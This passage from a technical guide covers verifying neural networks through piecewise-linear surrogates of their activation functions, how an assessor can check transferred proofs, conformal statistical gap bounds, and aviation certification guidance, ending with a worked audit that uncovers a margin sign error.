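| 16 | 5,846 | 2.2 | 9 |
| 32 | 9,791 | 2.8 | 10 |
| 64 | 14,857 | 3.7 | 11 |

Doubling the number of pieces adds only one cycle, because the unit finds the right piece by repeated halving. Going from 4 to 64 pieces makes the area almost six times larger and reduces the error bound given by the chord formula by a factor of 256. The number of cases for the verifier grows much faster than the area, so verification time is likely to limit the number of pieces before hardware does.

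The newer design by Sun and colleagues mixes constant, linear, quadratic and cubic pieces. Going from 8 to 16 pieces increases its area only from 6,204 to 6,800 µm². Four such units would add about 0.13% to the area of NVDLA, an open-source accelerator from NVIDIA. However, a verifier for piecewise-linear networks can't analyse the quadratic and cubic pieces exactly.

The gain for a whole network is smaller, since activations take up only part of the running time. Reggiani and colleagues report an average performance improvement of 35.7% across more than 700 models on existing accelerators, with speedups of up to 3.3 times for individual models. *Simplifying activations with linear approximations in neural networks* (2025) reports that DenseNet, an image classifier, ran 1.24 times faster on CIFAR-10, while accuracy fell from 99.40% to 98.97%. These accuracies look too high for DenseNet on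 new images, so they may have been measured on the training data.

Any speedup in software depends on the function and the platform. Reddy and Gujral, in *Improving Neural Network Efficiency Using Piecewise Linear Approximation of Activation Functions*, found that a piecewise-linear tanh ran faster without a significant loss of performance, but reported a contrary result for another function. An engineer should therefore time g on the target device before counting on a speedup.

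Hard activations are often used to replace smooth ones because they take less compute. *Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019), which presents a family of image networks for phones, replaces the sigmoid with min(max(x + 3, 0), 6)/6 and reports no discernible difference in accuracy. This function is piecewise linear, so the exact method of Antal and colleagues applies to it directly.

Hard-swish, which MobileNetV3 also uses, replaces swish, x·sigmoid(x). *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024) gives its middle piece as x(x + 3)/6, which is quadratic, so complete verifiers for piecewise-linear networks don't apply to it. They don't apply to the radio-signal accelerator in *StreamingDPD* (2026) either. Its two-piece quadratic sigmoid stays within 0.02 of the original, and its version of hard-swish differs from swish by up to 0.28. Speed also varies between platforms because, as *MobileOne* (2022)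 notes, only some hardware has an optimised hard-swish.

Hard activation functions are often too crude to put into a network trained with smooth ones. Hard tanh equals x between −1 and 1, so it turns the running example into y = 0.6x − 0.6, which falls to −1.2, while the minimum of f is −0.860. Networks that use hard functions should be trained with them from the start.

### Three options for the running example

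The specification is y ≥ −0.85 for x between −1 and 1.

If f is kept, no margin can make the specification provable, because it is false for f. With a spacing of 0.125, the transfer proves the weaker limit y ≥ −0.864.

If g is deployed with spacing 0.5, it satisfies the specification with a slack of 0.0053. That easily covers 32-bit rounding, which contributes at most about 0.000004 even in ReLU form. The corresponding bound for float16 is about 0.03, which exceeds the slack, so the proof wouldn't cover a float16 implementation.

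The device's table can serve as the surrogate. The 8-bit table without interpolation on [−4, 4] reaches −0.875, so the specification is false. Such a table is a sum of unit steps. The exact method of Antal and colleagues also covers unit-step activations, although each neuron may need many steps.

The specification holds if the device instead interpolates between entries at multiples of 0.25, stored in steps of 1/128, and keeps the interpolated values at higher precision. The entries for 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are 31/128, 59/128, 81/128 and 97/128. At x = −1, the first neuron gives −97/128 = −0.7578 and the second gives 0, so the third receives −0.4547. Interpolation turns this into −0.4213, and doubling gives the minimum output, −0.8426, which meets the specification with slack 0.0074. Rounding the interpolated values to steps of 1/128 could add an error of up to 0.017, which is more than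 the slack.

| | Keep f with a margin | Deploy g | Use the device's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the engineer must still bound | output gap, errors of deployed activations, rounding | rounding | rounding outside the table |
| Existing tests of f | still apply | need repeating | still apply if they ran on this device |
| Main advantage | the validated model stays unchanged | an exact result without a gap bound | an exact model of activations already in use |
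| Main drawback | some properties stay undecided | any output may change | many pieces, and a proof tied to one table |
| Result for y ≥ −0.85 | false | proved | false for the 8-bit steps, proved with interpolation |
| Best suited to | ample slack and expensive validation | little slack and validation still to come | a device with a coarse interpolated table |

### Does the pass make g safer?

If −0.85 is a hard physical limit, such as the end of an actuator's travel, g has a real advantage over f because g stays within the limit and f doesn't. This advantage applies only to this one property, and it is an accident of the approximation, since the more accurate surrogate with spacing 0.125 fails. An engineer who tries different spacings until one passes is therefore selecting a surrogate for its errors.

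Replacing f's output y with max(y, −0.85) is a less disruptive way to meet a hard limit. It guarantees the specification and changes the output by at most 0.010, on about 14% of the input interval, whereas replacing f with g changes the output by up to 0.0535.

If −0.85 is only an approximate requirement, the disagreement between f and g mainly shows that the limit is too close to the network's normal outputs. The slack of 0.0053 is a tenth of the largest change the replacement causes. The engineer should ask whether −0.90 would be acceptable, since the transfer proves that limit for f at spacing 0.25. If not, retraining the network to stay further from the limit is better than relying on the chords.

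### Choosing between f and g

Deploying g makes most sense when the proof is the main evidence of safety. With g deployed, any counterexample is a real failure of the network in use, and there is no undecided band. After changing the weights, the engineer can rerun the verifier without proving a new gap bound. Simple activations also vary less between platforms. MobileNetV3 uses the hard sigmoid partly because different approximations of the sigmoid can lose precision in quantised networks.

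The reason to keep f is that a proof may cover only the handful of properties in the specification, while most of what people know about the network comes from testing it. For a vehicle or a medical device, repeating those tests on the surrogate could take far more work than proving a gap bound, and certification rules may require retesting after any change to the model.

The best choice therefore depends largely on whether the network has already been validated. Before validation, g is usually better, because the team can fine-tune the network with piecewise-linear activations and validate only that version. After an expensive validation of f, the engineer should keep f if the specification's slack is larger than the gap bound, and consider g only for important properties that remain undecided after refinement.

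## Judging the evidence for a transfer

An assessor who receives a transferred proof usually has the files but no time to repeat the analysis. The claim might be that the code on a device keeps its output above a limit c for every input in a region. Most statements that support such a claim cover all inputs, so one counterexample refutes them, and short tests can find many mistakes. Passing the tests doesn't prove the claim, so the assessor still has to check how the engineer proved the ranges, errors and gap bound.

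### Seven items and a quick test for each

| Evidence | What to request | Quick test |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed function | exported file, number format, runtime version, device | Run the device on a few inputs and compare the outputs with a high-precision calculation of f. |
| Input region | limits in the units the network receives | Preprocess some recorded inputs and count how many fall outside. |
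| Preactivation ranges | the method, and the networks it covers | Run f and g on random inputs and some corners of the region, and look for values outside the ranges. |
| Activation errors | the formula, or the grid and its correction | Evaluate the error between the grid points. |
| Gap bound δ | sensitivity weights or the output of a differential tool | Search for an input where f and g differ by more than δ. |
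| Direction of the margin | the query given to the verifier | Replace δ with a huge number. The proof must now fail. |
| Verifier's log | version, options, query, result of every subproblem | Ask the verifier to prove something false about g. |

The first test can expose a wrong description of the code. In the running example, f(−1) is −0.8552. If the documents describe 32-bit code with a library tanh but the device returns −0.875 at x = −1, the device runs something else. The 8-bit tables for [−4, 4] give exactly −0.875.

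It is easy to get the units of the input region wrong. A change of ±0.1 on pixel values between 0 and 1 is ±25.5 on values between 0 and 255. The specification, the gap bound and the verifier's query must also use the same region. If the engineer split the region, the parts must cover all of it.

In the running example, one run of f at x = −0.88 is enough to show that the third neuron's range, which the engineer computed only on g, does not hold for f. Ranges estimated from sample data need the most careful checking, since they caused the overflows in encrypted networks.

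A claimed activation error of 0.0225 for T on [−1, 1] fails at z = 0.747, where the error is 0.0233. The engineer probably took the largest error on a grid and left out the correction, as the program by Schwartz and colleagues does. A claimed gap bound of 0.05 at spacing 0.5 also fails at x = −0.28, where f and g differ by 0.0535. In larger networks, following the gradient of the difference between f and g finds such inputs faster than random sampling.

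The margin test works because a huge margin makes every output of g count as a violation, so the proof should fail. If it still succeeds, the margin has the wrong sign. Each inequality in the specification needs its own test.

The assessor can test the verifier with any known value of g. At spacing 0.5, g(−1) is −0.8447, so a request to prove g(x) ≥ −0.84 must return a counterexample. If the verifier reports a proof instead, there is a fault in the query, the network file or the tool. The log should identify the network file by a checksum. Any subproblem that timed out must count as undecided in the final result.

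### What the largest sampled difference establishes

An engineer who can't prove a useful gap bound for a large network may estimate one from data. The simplest estimate is the largest difference between f and g on a set of test inputs. At spacing 0.5, the inputs −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 give a largest difference of 0.041, at x = 0.5. Any valid δ must therefore be at least 0.041. The sample gives no upper limit, and the true maximum is 0.0535.

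Random samples can also indicate how often large gaps occur, but not how large they can be. If a share ε of all inputs has a gap above some value, the probability that m independent random samples all miss those inputs is (1 − ε)^m. For ε = 5% and m = 99, this is 0.6%. So if none of 99 random samples has a gap above a value fixed in advance, larger gaps are probably rare.

### Conformal bounds

*Conformal inference* turns a sample into a bound with a stated probability. The engineer first finishes the surrogate, then proceeds as follows:

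1. Draw m new inputs from the distribution expected in use. None of them may have played a part in building g.
2. Compute the gap between f and g at each input and sort the gaps.
3. Use the ℓ-th smallest gap as the bound B.

The gap for one more input from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the sorted order, so it is at most B with probability at least ℓ/(m + 1). With m = 99 and ℓ = 95, that probability is at least 95%. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution or the structure of the network.

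That probability is an average over all the samples the engineer might have drawn, and the actual sample may be unlucky. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, therefore state two numbers: the share of inputs that B covers, and the confidence that it covers at least that share. If B is the second-largest gap, it can cover less than 1 − ε only when at most one sample comes from the share ε of inputs with the largest gaps. The confidence is then

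1 − (1 − ε)^m − mε(1 − ε)^(m−1).

The first row below is a small case for the running example, and the others are settings from the work of Hashemi and colleagues:

| Held-out inputs | Gap used as the bound | Share of inputs covered | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | second largest | at least 95% | 96.1% |
| 8,000 | second largest | at least 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 100,000 | second largest | at least 99.99% | 99.95% |
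| 200,000 | third largest | at least 99.99% | 99.99995% |

In the running example at spacing 0.5, let x be uniformly distributed on [−1, 1]. Exactly 5% of the inputs, those between about −0.325 and −0.225, have a gap above 0.0525. With 96.1% confidence, the second-largest of 99 sampled gaps is therefore at least 0.0525, and it can't exceed the true maximum of 0.0535. If the second-largest gap is 0.053, then y ≥ −0.898 for at least 95% of inputs with the same confidence, because g never falls below −0.8447. The best gap bound proved earlier, 0.057, gives y ≥ −0.902 for every input.

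The estimate comes so close to the maximum because the network has only one input and its gap changes smoothly. In a network with thousands of inputs, the largest gaps may occur in a part of the region too small for any practical sample to hit.

For a single specification, a conformal gap bound has little advantage over ordinary testing. If the engineer runs f itself on 8,000 random inputs and finds no violation, then with 99.97% confidence, at least 99.9% of inputs satisfy the specification. This test needs no surrogate, margin or verifier. The conformal bound is more useful when one sample has to serve many specifications, including ones not yet written.

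### Conformal bounds on large networks

In their slides for *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, Hashemi and colleagues describe a method that resembles a transfer. They start with a *segmentation network*, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image, and approximate it with a small neural network or a linear model. They compute a set that contains all of the simple model's outputs, then enlarge it by a box obtained from conformal inference. Unlike g, the simple model doesn't share the original network's weights.

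In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, they use a different surrogate:

1. Run f on a training sample, compress the outputs to a few main directions, and form the smallest convex set that contains the compressed points.
2. Define g(x) by running f on x, compressing the output, moving it to the nearest point of that set if it lies outside, and expanding it again.
3. On a fresh sample, compute f − g for every output, and divide each error by a typical size taken from training data. The largest ratio is the score of that input.
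4. Choose a high-ranking score as the bound, and enlarge the set accordingly.

This surrogate includes f itself, so no verifier analyses it. Its output set is known by construction, and all the uncertainty about f is in the sampled error. Taking the largest ratio in step 3 gives one guarantee for all outputs, whereas separate guarantees for millions of outputs would each add a chance of failure.

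They label a pixel robust if the lowest possible score of its class is above the highest possible score of every other class. The main experiments used 8,000 held-out inputs and the second-largest score:

| Images | Parameters | Outputs | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 14.8 million | 262,144 | 5.6 minutes |
| Retinal scans | 5.5 million | 92,416 | 9.8 minutes |
| Street scenes (CamVid) | 12.5 million | 8,294,400 | 18.3 minutes |

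On the same computer, the deterministic verifiers α,β-CROWN and NNV ran out of memory on all three networks. For one street scene, Hashemi and colleagues drew a million further samples. About three in a million fell outside the computed limits, while the guarantee allows 1,000 in a million. The observed outputs covered 53% of the width of those limits.

### Chosen and shifted inputs

The guarantee from Hashemi and colleagues applies to inputs drawn at random from the calibration distribution. In their experiments, the "adversary" darkens selected pixels by random amounts. They define a pixel as robust if no permitted change alters its class, but their guarantee allows exceptions in up to 0.1% of random changes, and an attacker can search for those. In the networks with hidden triggers that Zombori and colleagues built, a random sample would almost never contain the trigger.

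A change in ordinary operating conditions can also invalidate the bound. Suppose an engineer calibrates the running example on values of x between 0.6 and 1. The gap there never exceeds 0.02, so neither does the conformal bound. If the device later receives x = −0.28, the gap is 0.0535. A larger calibration sample from the old conditions wouldn't have helped. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* found that a change of dataset weakened a related conformal method in segmentation experiments on street scenes from Lisbon. It recommends continuous monitoring and recalibration.

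Even without any shift in the inputs, a bound that covers 99.9% of them leaves frequent exceptions. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second, a gap larger than the bound could occur every 33 seconds on average. The network may still meet the specification on those pictures, but the argument no longer guarantees it. Showing with 99.9% confidence that at most one input in a billion is an exception would take about seven billion held-out inputs, even if the bound is set to the largest gap found among them.

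Hashemi and colleagues argue that the method can give meaningful assurance where deterministic tools can't run. That is a good reason to accept it for random disturbances such as sensor noise, provided the engineer can justify the distribution. The method is a poor substitute for a proof when someone may choose the inputs. The assessor should also check the wording of the claim, because if the gap bound is statistical, the conclusion about the deployed network is statistical too, even if a complete verifier proved the property of the surrogate g exactly.

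### What certification documents ask

Aviation has some of the most detailed guidance on converting a trained model for its target hardware, but much of it is still in preparation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published two issues of a concept paper on machine learning. The first issue has separate headings for "Trained model implementation" and "Inference model verification", where the inference model is the version that runs on the target hardware. The second issue, titled "guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications", extends the guidance beyond systems that assist people to systems that work with them as a team.

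The implementation chapter of an earlier report by EASA and the company Daedalean has a section called "Transformations and preservations of properties", which follows sections on moving between environments and optimising the model. A transfer argument belongs under that heading because it shows which properties of f still hold for the deployed function, and with what margin.

*ForMuLA*, a report that EASA and Collins Aerospace published in April 2023, examines how formal methods can support certification. According to EASA, it addresses objectives on the stability of the learning algorithm and the trained model. The example in Collins Aerospace's slides (2023) is a network that estimates the remaining useful life of equipment. A proof about the trained model doesn't by itself cover a converted version, so an applicant who uses a converted version still needs the last steps of the transfer,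 from the trained model to that version.

EASA has since begun turning its guidance into rules. It published NPA 2025-07, a proposal on AI trustworthiness, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes the proposal as a response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months and that a second proposal was planned for 2026.

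The industry standard is also unfinished, so an assessor can't yet cite it as a published standard. EUROCAE and SAE International, which write technical standards for aviation, are preparing it jointly as ED-324 and ARP6983. In August 2025, the committee planned to publish it in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

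According to the committee's slides, which are based on the seventh draft, the standard's first issue will be limited to models that learn from labelled data and don't change in use. It will also exclude functions above assurance level C, the middle of five levels, so it wouldn't cover functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. In the draft, assurance applies to an "ML constituent", which is one or more models together with the data processing they need, implemented in hardware or software. This supports the first item on the assessor's list, because a proof about f alone leaves out the preprocessing and the code on the device.

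### An audit of the running example

Suppose an engineer claims that a device satisfies y ≥ −0.858 for every x in [−1, 1]. The file describes 32-bit code and a surrogate with spacing 0.125. It gives a gap bound of 0.0068 and a log in which a complete verifier reports a proof. The assessor works through the evidence:

1. At x = −1, the device returns −0.8552, which agrees with f.
2. The gap bound and the verifier's query both use the region [−1, 1].
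3. The listed ranges contain every preactivation of f and g that the assessor finds.
4. The chord formula gives an activation error of at most 0.0015. Multiplying by 4.4 gives 0.0066, so the stated gap bound of 0.0068 is safe.
5. The rounding bound of 0.0000012 is too small to affect the result.
6. The log shows that the verifier searched for an input with g(x) < −0.8648 and found none.

The limit in the log, −0.858 − 0.0068 = −0.8648, is wrong. The engineer subtracted the margin from the specification's limit to make it stricter, but the query describes a violation, and a stricter specification must count more outputs as violations. The margin should be added, so the correct query is g(x) < −0.858 + 0.0068 = −0.8512.

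A reader can use the huge-margin test to find the mistake without knowing the query format. With δ = 10, the engineer's script searches for g(x) < −10.858, finds nothing and reports a proof.

When the assessor runs the correct query and asks for the worst input, the verifier returns x = −0.875, the same input that refuted this limit for f in the refinement loop. The device outputs −0.8598 at that input, so the claim is also false for the deployed function.

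The surrogate and the gap bound are still sound, so the engineer can either claim the weaker limit that follows from them for the device, −0.8641, or change the network.
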